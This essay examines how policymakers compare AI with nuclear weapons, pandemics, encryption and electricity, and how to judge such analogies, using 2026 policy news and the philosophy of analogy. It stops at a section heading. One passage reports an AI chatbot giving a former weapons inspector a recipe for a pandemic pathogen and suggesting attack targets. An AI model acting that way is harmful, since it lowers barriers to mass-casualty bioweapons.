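# Comparing AI with Nuclear Weapons, Pandemics and Other Technologies: How to Judge the Analogies Used in AI Policy

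## Which technologies AI is compared with, and why policymakers use comparisons

AI governance is the laws, government decisions, international agreements and company rules that determine who may build and use artificial intelligence, and on what terms. The people who work on it have few past AI disasters and almost no AI treaties to learn from, so they often argue from other technologies and events, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, genetic engineering, encryption, aviation and electricity. A minister who thinks AI is like the atomic bomb will look for treaties and inspectors, while one who thinks it is like electricity may worry mainly that her country is adopting it too slowly.

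### What governments are deciding in 2026

Much of the argument in late 2026 concerns the release of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets developers show these models to US national security agencies in a 30-day window before launch. Participation is voluntary, and the agencies gained no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) nevertheless called the result a de facto licensing system, though outsiders do not know which models it covers. Six large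 technology companies have also signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits. Its first deadlines include hiring an external auditor by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

On November 16 the US Commerce Department also issued an export control rule for advanced processors. Exporters need a license to supply them to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will provide large amounts of compute (the chips and processing time used to train or run AI models) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the rule aims to make it harder for China to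 train its best models on American chips.

Governments have agreed on little so far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries decided in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for serious incidents. The channel was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The supply chain accord in that headline is between the US and nine partners and does not include China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

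Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are also reportedly preparing for emergencies by rehearsing scenarios in which an AI system damages banks, telecommunications or the power supply (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). Think tanks have started to advise governments on such emergencies, as the Institute for Government does in Britain with *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*.

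### The parts of a comparison

The US–China channel drew comparisons almost as soon as the two governments had agreed on it. Berkowitz reported that some people likened it to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct line between Washington and Moscow.

An analogy is a comparison from which someone draws a prediction or a recommendation. The source case is the earlier technology or event that supplies the lesson, here the line between the two nuclear powers. The target case is what the lesson is applied to. It may be AI as a whole, but it is often one particular AI problem, here the danger that an AI accident in one country looks like an attack to the other. The lesson is that rivals who distrust each other can still keep a misunderstanding from growing into a war if their leaders can talk quickly. Officials have given much the same purpose for the new channel. The comparison doesn't help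 decide what sort of AI incident should lead someone to use the channel, a question the two governments left open.

Nuclear fission is also the usual example of a dual-use technology, one with both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. It generates electricity in power stations, and it was used in the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. AI is dual-use too, because a model that finds security flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them or help an extortionist exploit them. This similarity doesn't show whether AI resembles nuclear weapons in other ways.

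### Which comparisons people make

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 comparisons in a 2023 survey, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He defined them broadly. Strictly speaking, a metaphor only implies a likeness between two unlike things, while an analogy is supposed to explain or predict something. Maas used the two words almost interchangeably, on the ground that people seem to process both in similar ways. He sorted the 55 by the aspect of AI that each brings forward:

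- **Essence**, or what AI is. People who call AI a black box are worried about opacity and missing accountability. Those who call it a trick think the industry exaggerates.
- **Operation**, or how it works. To call AI an agent is to raise the old problem of getting a delegate to do what the person in charge wants. To call it a "stochastic parrot" is to say that it mimics language without understanding.
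- **Relation**, or how humans stand toward it. If AI is a tool, the questions are about reliability. If it is more like an animal, they are about the owner's liability and perhaps about cruelty.
- **Function**, or what people do with it. This is the largest group, and it contains both nuclear weapons (races between states, proliferation) and electricity (use in every industry, effects on inequality).
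- **Impact**, or the side effects. Here AI appears as a pollutant, as a revolution, or as a source of global catastrophe.

Some of these comparisons contradict each other, as The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* illustrates. Calling AI a black box implies that nobody can see into it, whereas calling it an organism implies that scientists can study and explain it.

Most of the 55 comparisons in the survey are not source cases. "Black box" and "agent", for example, are descriptions and have no past policy attached to them. Nuclear weapons and electricity have decades of policy behind them, some of it successful, which makes them attractive to people writing laws. The survey has no separate entry for pandemics. The closest is the "algorithmic black swan", a label for rare disasters that markets will not prevent, which leads people who use it to call for "algorithmic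 preparedness".

By 2026 the pandemic comparison was common, and people used it for different ends. The columnist Thomas Friedman, in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, recalled Trump's reassurances of February 2020 and argued that Covid-19 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 were both failures of imagination. He wanted Washington and Beijing to agree on guardrails before a comparable AI disaster. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, expected AI-enabled cyberattacks "potentially as dramatic as Covid" and drew a lesson about national resilience. Vighi (2026), a critic who quotes Lawrence in *Preparedness*, suspects that such talk protects the economic order that produced the risk. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* uses Covid-19 to argue for limiting governors' powers before an AI emergency. It points out that Michigan's highest court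 struck down a 1945 emergency law, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days, only after officials had already used the powers. A government could follow both Friedman's and Cato's recommendations, although Friedman wants the state to do more and Cato wants to restrict what it can do.

The other main comparisons are used more consistently. People who propose an international AI body often model it on an existing one, and those who compare AI with nuclear weapons choose the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In the Tom's Hardware report, a former OpenAI safety employee blamed current risks on the lack of a safety culture like the one aviation and nuclear power developed through experience. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked in a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and cited human cloning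 and germline modification as technologies that society had already halted. Opponents of limits on publishing AI models cite the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict the export of encryption software. They also cite computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who popularized the slogan "AI is the new electricity", has argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

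| Source case | Who invokes it | Policy they support with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Commentators on the US–China talks; advocates of an international AI agency | A crisis line between rivals; inspections |
| Pandemics | Friedman; Neil Lawrence; the Cato Institute | US–China guardrails; resilience to cyberattack; limits on emergency powers |
| Genetic engineering | The Future of Life Institute | A pause in training the most powerful models |
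| Encryption and computer security | Opponents of limits on publishing models | Open release; no export limits on software |
| Aviation (with nuclear power) | A former OpenAI safety employee | A safety culture inside AI companies |
| Electricity | Andrew Ng | Wide adoption; rules for uses, not for the technology |

Some people make several comparisons at once. In a short 2023 statement, AI researchers and executives grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

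### How a comparison gets into policy

Maas distinguished five stages at which a comparison can affect what happens to a technology. The first comes before there is anything to regulate, when metaphors influence what engineers build and investors fund. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors abandoned its EV1. Soviet ideologues of the early 1950s, by contrast, condemned cybernetics and its comparison of humans to machines, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987. At the second stage, a comparison affects who studies the technology's consequences. For example, legal scholars engaged more productively with software once they could treat code as something like a legal text.

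The third stage is setting the political agenda. Campaigners helped to get blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines banned by focusing on the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots". At the fourth stage, officials choose among remedies, and the comparison they already have in mind makes some remedies look natural. If they think of AI systems as products, they will turn to product safety law. That law does little about dangers that arise while a company is developing a model, and it deals badly with violations of fundamental rights that nobody can describe as harm to a consumer.

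The last stage is legislatures and courts. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others answered that such a program is more like an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none, a comparison that would favor the companies in a copyright case. Definitions can also affect legal outcomes. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and asked a White House adviser to draft a new statutory definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the new term changes little for now. But if Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, every law that relies on the old one would cover different products.

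Most of Maas's evidence for these effects is historical, and in historical cases it is hard to separate the influence of a metaphor from the interests of the people who used it. The US military, for example, described "cyberspace" as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, and then acquired a Cyber Command, but it might well have wanted one without the metaphor. A 2011 experiment provides more direct evidence. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned toward policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. A majority of the "virus" group still preferred law and order, but it was smaller than in the "beast" group. The metaphor changed some opinions, which can be enough to decide a close vote, but its effect was much weaker than people who write about framing sometimes claim.

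### A court that chose the newspaper

Judges are more exposed to the effect than voters, because they must follow precedent and so have to decide which earlier case a new one resembles. In one of the survey's internet examples, a legal rule depended on that decision.

A group of New York residents who promoted democracy in China sued Baidu, which runs China's dominant search engine, alleging that it had removed their websites from its US search results at the Chinese government's request. In 2014 a federal court in New York dismissed the suit. The judge reasoned that a search engine organizes information as a newspaper editor does when choosing which stories to run. In 1974 the Supreme Court had struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from politicians they had criticized, and by the same reasoning the state could not tell Baidu which websites to list.

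Heather Whitney's *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy* (2018) sets out the form of the argument: A does *x* and merits treatment *y*; B also does *x*; so B merits *y* as well. Whitney saw two ways to attack it. The first is to deny that *x* is the reason for *y*. An ice cream shop may reprimand an employee for eating a sundae without permission, but it would be absurd for a university to reprimand a professor for the same act. Similarly, grocery stores convey information by how they arrange things, but nobody treats their shelves as editorials. The second is to find a rival source case. Law schools organize recruitment fairs and decide which employers to invite, but the courts have allowed the government to insist that they include military recruiters. If Baidu is compared with a law school, the plaintiffs may get their websites listed again.

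Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, replied to Whitney in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and proposed a third comparison, with cable television companies. Cable companies carry other people's speech and have some choice over whose speech they carry, and the Supreme Court has let the government regulate them when it has an important enough reason. Lakier thought search engines were more like cable companies than newspapers for two reasons. A newspaper is legally responsible for what it prints, while US law largely shields a search engine from liability for the sites it lists. Readers also take a newspaper's articles as a sign of its outlook, but they don't read search results that way. She acknowledged one weakness in the comparison, which is that cable companies have often held local monopolies because their networks are expensive to build, while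 a search engine needs no such network.

The facts about Baidu are the same under all three comparisons, but the government can do almost nothing under the newspaper comparison and can regulate within limits under the cable comparison. Later courts mostly used the newspaper comparison. One held that Google's removal of 231 websites belonging to a marketing firm's clients was protected speech, whether or not it was fair. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech and the Regulation of Social Media Content*, comparing social media companies with news editors would also give them the broadest protection available. Courts may next have to choose a comparison for chatbots. A court that likens a chatbot to a search engine could give its maker the same protection from liability, whereas one that sees the chatbot as the author of its own sentences would leave the maker liable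 for false and defamatory output.

### Why people reach for comparisons

Whitney concluded that courts should, where possible, drop analogies in such cases and reason directly from the purposes of free speech. Lakier objected on practical grounds that those purposes, such as democracy or the search for truth, are so general that judges will nearly always disagree about what they require. Judges can still agree that one case resembles another even when they disagree about the purpose of free speech. Comparison also constrains judges somewhat, because they must be ready to apply what they decide for one speaker to the next.

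Much the same is true outside the courts. Maas pointed out that extending an existing law is easier than passing a new one, and that extending an existing treaty can save many years of negotiation. People also tend to judge a new thing by whatever familiar thing comes to mind most easily, and they are more comfortable with rules they already have. Comparisons also help explain a subject to people who lack the time or training for the technical version, including most legislators. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes how metaphors do the same for society at large by making a strange technology familiar enough to talk about.

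Policymakers also use comparisons because they lack direct evidence about the AI disasters that most alarm experts. An aviation regulator can count crashes and work out which repairs prevented them, but no comparable record exists for these disasters. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that even concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war are still missing. Officials who must decide before such a record exists can reasonably use evidence from another field. If they refused all comparisons, they would have to rely on their own intuitions, which probably rest on comparisons they have not noticed.

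A rule borrowed from another technology may stay in force after the similarity that justified it has gone. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed level of performance, which made no allowance for computers improving. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but its drafters did not foresee a later Soviet system that could send warheads through space without technically putting them in orbit. The November 2026 chip rule also depends on a number, so the 1990s export restrictions deserve some attention from the people who will have to update it.

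Maas declined to say which comparisons are best. He thinks a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and he recommended that policymakers ask which features of AI a comparison highlights, which it obscures, and what other comparison they could have chosen. That approach is fair for a label such as "black box", but too lenient for many of the comparisons in the table. For example, the argument that a hotline will keep AI incidents from escalating because one helped in the Cold War makes a claim about cause and effect, which may be false.

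## Find out what the comparison is meant to prove

"AI is like a pandemic" is harder to check than the claim about the hotline, because people use it to say at least five different things, some of which could be true and others false.

Someone who compares AI with pandemics may be making a claim about *priority*, that AI deserves as much attention and money as pandemics do. The claim may instead be about *mechanism*, that harm from AI passes from one victim to the next, as a virus does. A claim about *course* is that AI will unfold at a similar pace, with a long quiet period and then a few weeks of rapid change. People who say that AI is now where Covid-19 was in February 2020 usually mean this. A claim about *institution* is that the same kind of body should be in charge, for example a World Health Organization for AI. A claim about *response* is that the measures governments use against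 outbreaks, such as surveillance, stockpiling and restricting movement, will also work against AI.

Showing that a risk deserves priority does very little to show how to respond to it. Road crashes kill more people worldwide than malaria does, which is a good reason to spend money on road safety, but mosquito nets don't prevent crashes. The right response mostly depends on how the harm happens. Quarantine stops a disease because the disease spreads through contact between people, so anyone who wants to quarantine an AI model should be able to say what would otherwise spread, and how. An exception is rehearsing an emergency with the people who would have to handle it, which probably helps whatever the emergency is. A government can copy that from pandemic planning without believing that AI behaves like a virus.

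Institution claims often come as labels. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation contrasts "an FDA for AI" with "an MPAA for AI". Someone who uses the first label is asking for government approval, like that of the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Someone who uses the second is asking the industry to regulate itself, as film studios do through their trade body, the Motion Picture Association of America, which rates their films. The essay objects to both labels, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology (one used across the whole economy) and not a single industry or set of products. Calls for an atomic energy agency for AI are also institution claims.

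Some comparisons are not meant to prove anything. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many don't depend on a close similarity. Some authors borrow a concept, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals in AI might behave. Others look for policies that failed, or cite proposals from the 1940s to show that serious people once considered radical measures. Hatz argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons miss these uses, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right, but an author who goes on to recommend the policy is making a response claim, and then the differences matter.

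### Khong's six tasks

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the same problem in the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send combat troops to the South. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers kept referring to Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, to the Korean War, and to Dien Bien Phu, where the French lost their war in Indochina in 1954. Many scholars suspected that such talk only justified decisions which the advisers had reached on other grounds. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argued that the comparisons also helped them decide, and listed six tasks that an analogy can perform for a policymaker:

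1. It defines the situation.
2. It indicates what is at stake.
3. It suggests what to do.
4. It predicts whether an option will succeed.
5. It helps judge whether the option is morally right.
6. It warns of the option's dangers.

Officials used Korea for all six. It made Vietnam look like an invasion of the South by the communist North rather than a civil war. It raised the stakes from one small country to the containment of communism, and it suggested sending American troops. Since the United States had saved South Korea, the officials could expect to succeed again, and they could see themselves as defending a victim of aggression. They also remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced too far north. Khong used this memory to explain why Johnson escalated gradually and did not invade North Vietnam. The Rockefeller Foundation's essay mentions the same debate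 but interprets "more like Korea" as a quagmire to avoid. On Khong's account, Korea was mainly an argument for intervening, so we can't tell what a speaker wants to prove just from the name of the source case.

The five claims match Khong's tasks fairly closely. They state what would have to be true for a comparison to perform those tasks well for the person deciding.

| Kind of claim | What "AI is like a pandemic" then means | Khong's nearest task |
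|---|---|---|
| Priority | AI deserves as much attention as pandemics | Indicating the stakes |
| Mechanism | Harm passes from one victim to the next | Defining the situation |
| Course | By the time the harm is obvious, it is late to act | Defining the situation; warning of the danger of waiting |
| Institution | A body like the World Health Organization should be in charge | Suggesting what to do |
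| Response | Surveillance, stockpiles or restrictions will work | Suggesting what to do; predicting success; warning of side effects |

The table has no row for the moral task. Someone who cites the lockdowns of 2020 to argue that no government should close data centers by decree may hold that view even if closing them would work. Evidence about viruses and computers will not settle that argument, so it is best to have it separately.

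Khong's list also helps explain why people accept parts of a comparison that nobody has argued for. An official who agrees that the stakes with AI are as high as in a pandemic already has in mind a definition of the situation and a set of familiar measures, although nobody has yet given a reason for either.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

The one-sentence 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It compares the three risks only in priority, and does not say that they are equally likely, arise in the same way, or could be dealt with by the same institutions. A critic can reject it by arguing that the chance of extinction is too small to belong on the list, but not by pointing out that AI isn't contagious. The comparison serves the second of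 Khong's tasks, which is to show what is at stake. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, explained that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

The sentence claimed so little that a wide range of people could sign it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These signatories would probably not have agreed on a law. But because the sentence claimed so little, it also gave governments no guidance on what to do.

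The organizers went further on the same day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk "on scale with nuclear war" in its headline, which is a claim about size. In the release, Hendrycks said that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before Covid-19, and that it was not too early to set up guardrails and institutions for AI. He added that countries had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. This is close to a response claim, though he did not ask for the same treaties. The headline of Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* simplifies further, attributing to "industry leaders" a comparison of size that is not in the sentence they signed.

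### Jack Clark's lecture

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used a comparison with COVID to make a different claim, about how events unfold. In a lecture at Oxford on May 20, 2026, he said that if people stand by while AI systems multiply, they will be "forced into reactivity", as societies were when they acted too late against what he called "the COVID exponential". The comparison takes up a single sentence near the end of the published text, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026).

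If infections double every three days, 100 of them become about 100,000 in a month, and a government that waits one more week has five times as many to deal with. Drastic measures would achieve most early on, when the numbers look too small to justify them.

To apply this to AI, one has to say what is doubling. Clark's main evidence was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 40 tests of what AI models can do. He expects progress to continue because companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing facilities, and perhaps to speed up once an AI system can design its own successor. He compared that last step to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head, so the mechanism he had in mind was not infection. His evidence that AI is improving fast is good. But the index measures ability, whereas a count of infections measures harm directly.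 Clark's sentence therefore also depends on the premise that harm from AI will grow as suddenly as ability does, or that institutions will need as long to adapt as they did in 2020.

Clark did not make a response claim either. In 2020, acting early meant closing things. Clark said that slowing AI down would probably be good if countries could coordinate it, but he thought competition between companies and states stood in the way. He asked his audience to accept that the systems will get better and to decide what to do with them, and his examples were his own use of AI for research and Anthropic's use of it throughout the company. The Covid comparison supports doing something soon, but it doesn't support choosing this response over a stricter one.

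NDTV reported a slightly different comparison, in which Clark likened people's lack of preparation for AI to how unprepared they had been for Covid-19 and other pandemics. In his published text, which he edited lightly for readers, Clark wrote about acting too late. A country can have plans and supplies but wait too long to use them, or it can act at once without any supplies. Readers of the news report will probably conclude that the lesson is to stockpile and plan, but the published sentence supports deciding in advance what evidence should trigger action.

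### Neil Lawrence and the attack on the benefits system

On the night of November 26, 2026, hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and welfare benefits. The department took several online services offline as a precaution, some for more than 48 hours, and brought in 600 extra staff for its phone lines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Regular payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of Parliament that the speed and nature of the activity showed the attackers had used AI tools. The government has not said which tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding.

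Lawrence was discussing this attack on Times Radio when he made his "as dramatic as Covid" remark. The remark is about the stakes, and therefore about how much priority the threat should get. He did not say that cyberattacks spread like a virus. He also urged leaders to deal with weaknesses in the systems at their source. His lesson about national resilience is a loose claim about institutions and response, that the whole state is responsible for protecting against such attacks, not only each department's computer staff.

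An essay in the newsletter Savage Minds, which reports his words, adds the missing claim. It lists three likenesses between a "digital pandemic" and Covid-19: malicious software jumps between connected systems as a virus does between people, a large attack could shut down daily life, and digital defenses are as underfunded as public health was before 2020. Only the first is about how attacks spread, and there is little evidence for it in this case. IBTimes UK reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, in which automated tools search internet-connected systems for weaknesses. That is more like a burglar trying every door in the street than like contagion. Some malicious software copies itself from machine to machine, but nobody has reported that this happened at the department.

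The Centre also said that the weaknesses in these attacks were not new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of ordinary hackers but made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. If so, the remedy is still largely to fix known flaws, but faster. Lawrence's advice fits this well, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with Covid.

His claim about size is harder to judge, partly because "dramatic" could refer to deaths, cost or disruption. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The attack on the department was far smaller than the pandemic on every one of these measures, but this does not refute Lawrence, who was talking about a future event. The Centre itself forecasts that AI-powered malware is highly likely to play a part in a ransomware attack (one in which criminals lock up data and demand payment) on critical infrastructure by 2028. A single attack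 on a water company would make that forecast correct and still be far smaller than Covid.

The incident also fits poorly with the comparison to unprepared health systems. Burnham said that officials had been ready for the scenario and carried out "a well-rehearsed plan", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he has ordered a review. But if the review confirms his account, the attack will be an example of planning that worked.

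### Causing a pandemic and resembling one

In 2023 the scientist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought a sealed container to a building next to the West Wing of the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, if assembled properly, could cause a deadly pandemic. According to a commentary from the research organization RAND, an AI chatbot had given him the recipe and suggested weather conditions and targets for an attack. He wanted to show officials how far AI had lowered the barriers to making such weapons.

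Casagrande was making a claim about causation. AI might help someone cause a pandemic even if AI development is nothing like an outbreak, just as a match can start a forest fire without resembling one. Controlling the sale of matches is also a different job from cutting firebreaks. Clark's point about acting late doesn't depend on a causal link, and would be just as strong if AI models knew no biology.

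The two claims are easy to confuse because the same people make both. Clark's lecture also included a prediction that by November 2026 AI systems would be good enough at biology to add to the risk of bioweapons spreading. Hendrycks's organization had put AI next to pandemics on a list of priorities, and he also warned a reporter about AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, according to Bova in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. So Hendrycks treats pandemics both as a risk to list beside AI and as something AI might cause. Those two entries on the list overlap, and money for vaccines could reduce both risks.

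The difference matters most when someone proposes "pandemic preparedness for AI". If the worry is an engineered virus, then vaccine capacity and disease surveillance are sensible AI policy, since they work on the virus no matter who or what helped design it. They do nothing about a model that breaks into a pension system. To deal with that, a government would need measures that are *like* vaccines or surveillance in some useful respect, and whoever proposes them has to show that such measures exist. Evidence that chatbots can help with bioweapons strongly supports spending on actual vaccines and surveillance, but it gives no support to the supposed equivalents for hacking.

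### What the speakers gain

All of these people had something to gain. The Center for AI Safety works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, partly through advocacy, so it benefits when the public takes those risks seriously. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. Clark's company sells the technology he was warning about, and TechCentral.ie notes that some critics and politicians accuse the company of using safety warnings to influence regulation and gain a market advantage. The Savage Minds essay argues more broadly that the firms warning of catastrophe also sell protection against it, and that even the expectation of a disaster is good for the cybersecurity business. Lawrence holds a Cambridge chair named after DeepMind, although he also criticised large technology companies.

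Research on foreign policy gives some support to this suspicion. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, distinguishes analogies that help people reason from those that help them justify a decision, and argues that justification has become more common since the attacks of September 11, 2001. His older example is from the Suez crisis of 1956, when the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wanted American support for a military operation and wrote to President Eisenhower that Egypt's leader was behaving as Hitler had in the 1930s. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* goes further and suggests that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already. Khong is less cynical, and has reason to be, because Johnson's advisers also talked about Korea in private, where they had no public to win over.

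A speaker's motives don't show whether a comparison is apt. Eden's was poor because Egypt in 1956 had nothing like Germany's power to conquer its neighbors, and it would have been just as poor coming from a neutral historian. If Clark is wrong about the course of AI, it will be because the harm grows slowly enough for governments to catch up, regardless of what Anthropic earns. Motives can also be found on every side. A company that sells AI may profit from frightening regulators into rules that only large firms can afford, but it may also profit from telling customers that there is nothing to fear, so pointing to its profit motive doesn't help us decide which statement is true.

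A speaker's motive still matters when outsiders have to take the speaker's word for something, such as a company's account of what its unreleased models can do. Knowing the motive also helps readers guess which parts of the source case the speaker may have left out. For example, an executive who cites Covid-19 as a lesson about acting early has little reason to mention that some governments acted early by ordering businesses to close.

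## Test whether the lesson carries over: criteria and a worked example

Counting the features two cases share doesn't reliably show whether a lesson carries over from one to the other. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the electricity he could produce in a laboratory, including its color, crooked path and power to melt metal. Pointed metal rods attracted the laboratory kind, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too, and he was right. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used the same method on the other planets. Like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so he thought it reasonable to suppose that something lives on them, but nobody has found life there yet.

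Both examples appear in Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), which points out that nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for reasoning by analogy. Textbooks advise that more similarities make an analogy stronger and more differences make it weaker, but many similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion. The textbook rules also conflict. The logician Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument fairly plausible because its conclusion was so modest, whereas John Stuart Mill apparently rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

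### Likenesses between cases and reasons within them

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy as a table with two columns, one for the source case and one for the target. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the two cases. Vertical relations connect the facts within one case, usually as cause and effect. Reid's list consists almost entirely of horizontal relations. Sunlight clearly has something to do with life on Earth, but a moon may not, and he gives no way to tell which likenesses matter.

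Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable analogy. The two cases must share observable features. In the source case, those features must be causally connected to whatever someone wants to carry over. And no one must have shown that the target lacks something essential to the source. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat by treating heat as a fluid. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so the analogy failed Hesse's third condition once they discovered that heat is not conserved.

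Bartha finds these conditions too strict. Franklin's argument was good even though he knew of no causal connection between his twelve features and the thirteenth, only that they occurred together in the laboratory. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion. The fact that an airliner flies and an AI model doesn't matters a great deal for a lesson about ice on wings, but hardly at all for one about getting people to admit mistakes.

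The psychologist Dedre Gentner reached a similar view by asking how people understand analogies. Someone who hears that a battery is like a reservoir understands that both store energy and release it to power something, whatever their shapes. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that people drop the features of single objects and keep the relations between objects, and that they prefer relations that belong to a connected system. When they compare the atom with the solar system, they keep the fact that the sun is heavier than the planets, because mass, attraction and orbit depend on one another, and ignore that it is hotter. In AI policy, the relations worth looking for are mostly between people, such as who knows about a danger and who can stop it.

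A large shared structure still doesn't guarantee a good argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for the earlier Mars, despite the weaker match. Anyone who uses an analogy has to know whether each shared factor helps produce the result or works against it.

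Policymakers also have reason to distrust the first comparison that comes to mind. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to find a persuasive analogy for a situation. The situation had the same underlying structure as a scene from a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When it also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with only 30% when it didn't. People who know a field well are better at finding cases with the same structure. A minister who reads about software that copies itself will probably think of a virus, even if another case would be more useful, so she would do well to ask a few specialists what they would compare the software with.

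Bartha's own theory has two conditions. First, the source case must show a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the result someone wants to carry over. Second, there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, which means above all that no known difference would break it. According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, he thought earlier accounts relied too heavily on horizontal relations, the similarities between the two cases. An assessor who follows him works out the vertical relation, the connection within the source case, before looking at differences.

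British judges applied conditions much like these in the 1930s and 1940s. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer responsible for the illness of a customer who had found a dead snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness would hurt someone, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court extended the rule to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made an elevator collapse. But the rule did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane looks much more like an elevator than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the bottle and the elevator belong together because neither victim could have checked for the danger. The workman's knowledge is a relevant difference because it removes the reason the lesson held in the source case, whereas the size of the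 crane does not. The first condition fails in Heather Whitney's ice cream shop example, where a reprimand that makes sense in the shop would be absurd at a university.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that general conditions help much in judging analogies, because in his view every good analogy depends on particular facts. Galileo, for example, saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that the moon had mountains. He could infer this because light and shadow behave the same way there as on Earth. Bartha objects that if Norton is right, there are no useful criteria for most analogies. The dispute matters less for policy than it seems, because Bartha's conditions can help an official see which facts to look for, but she will still need someone who knows aviation, or AI, to find them.

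It also helps to decide beforehand how much the analogy has to prove. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that scientists had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. The curled tails were a good reason to test the drug, but they would not have justified selling it without those tests. Many comparisons in AI policy are strong enough to justify a trial program, but far fewer could justify a permanent law.

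### Neustadt and May's questions

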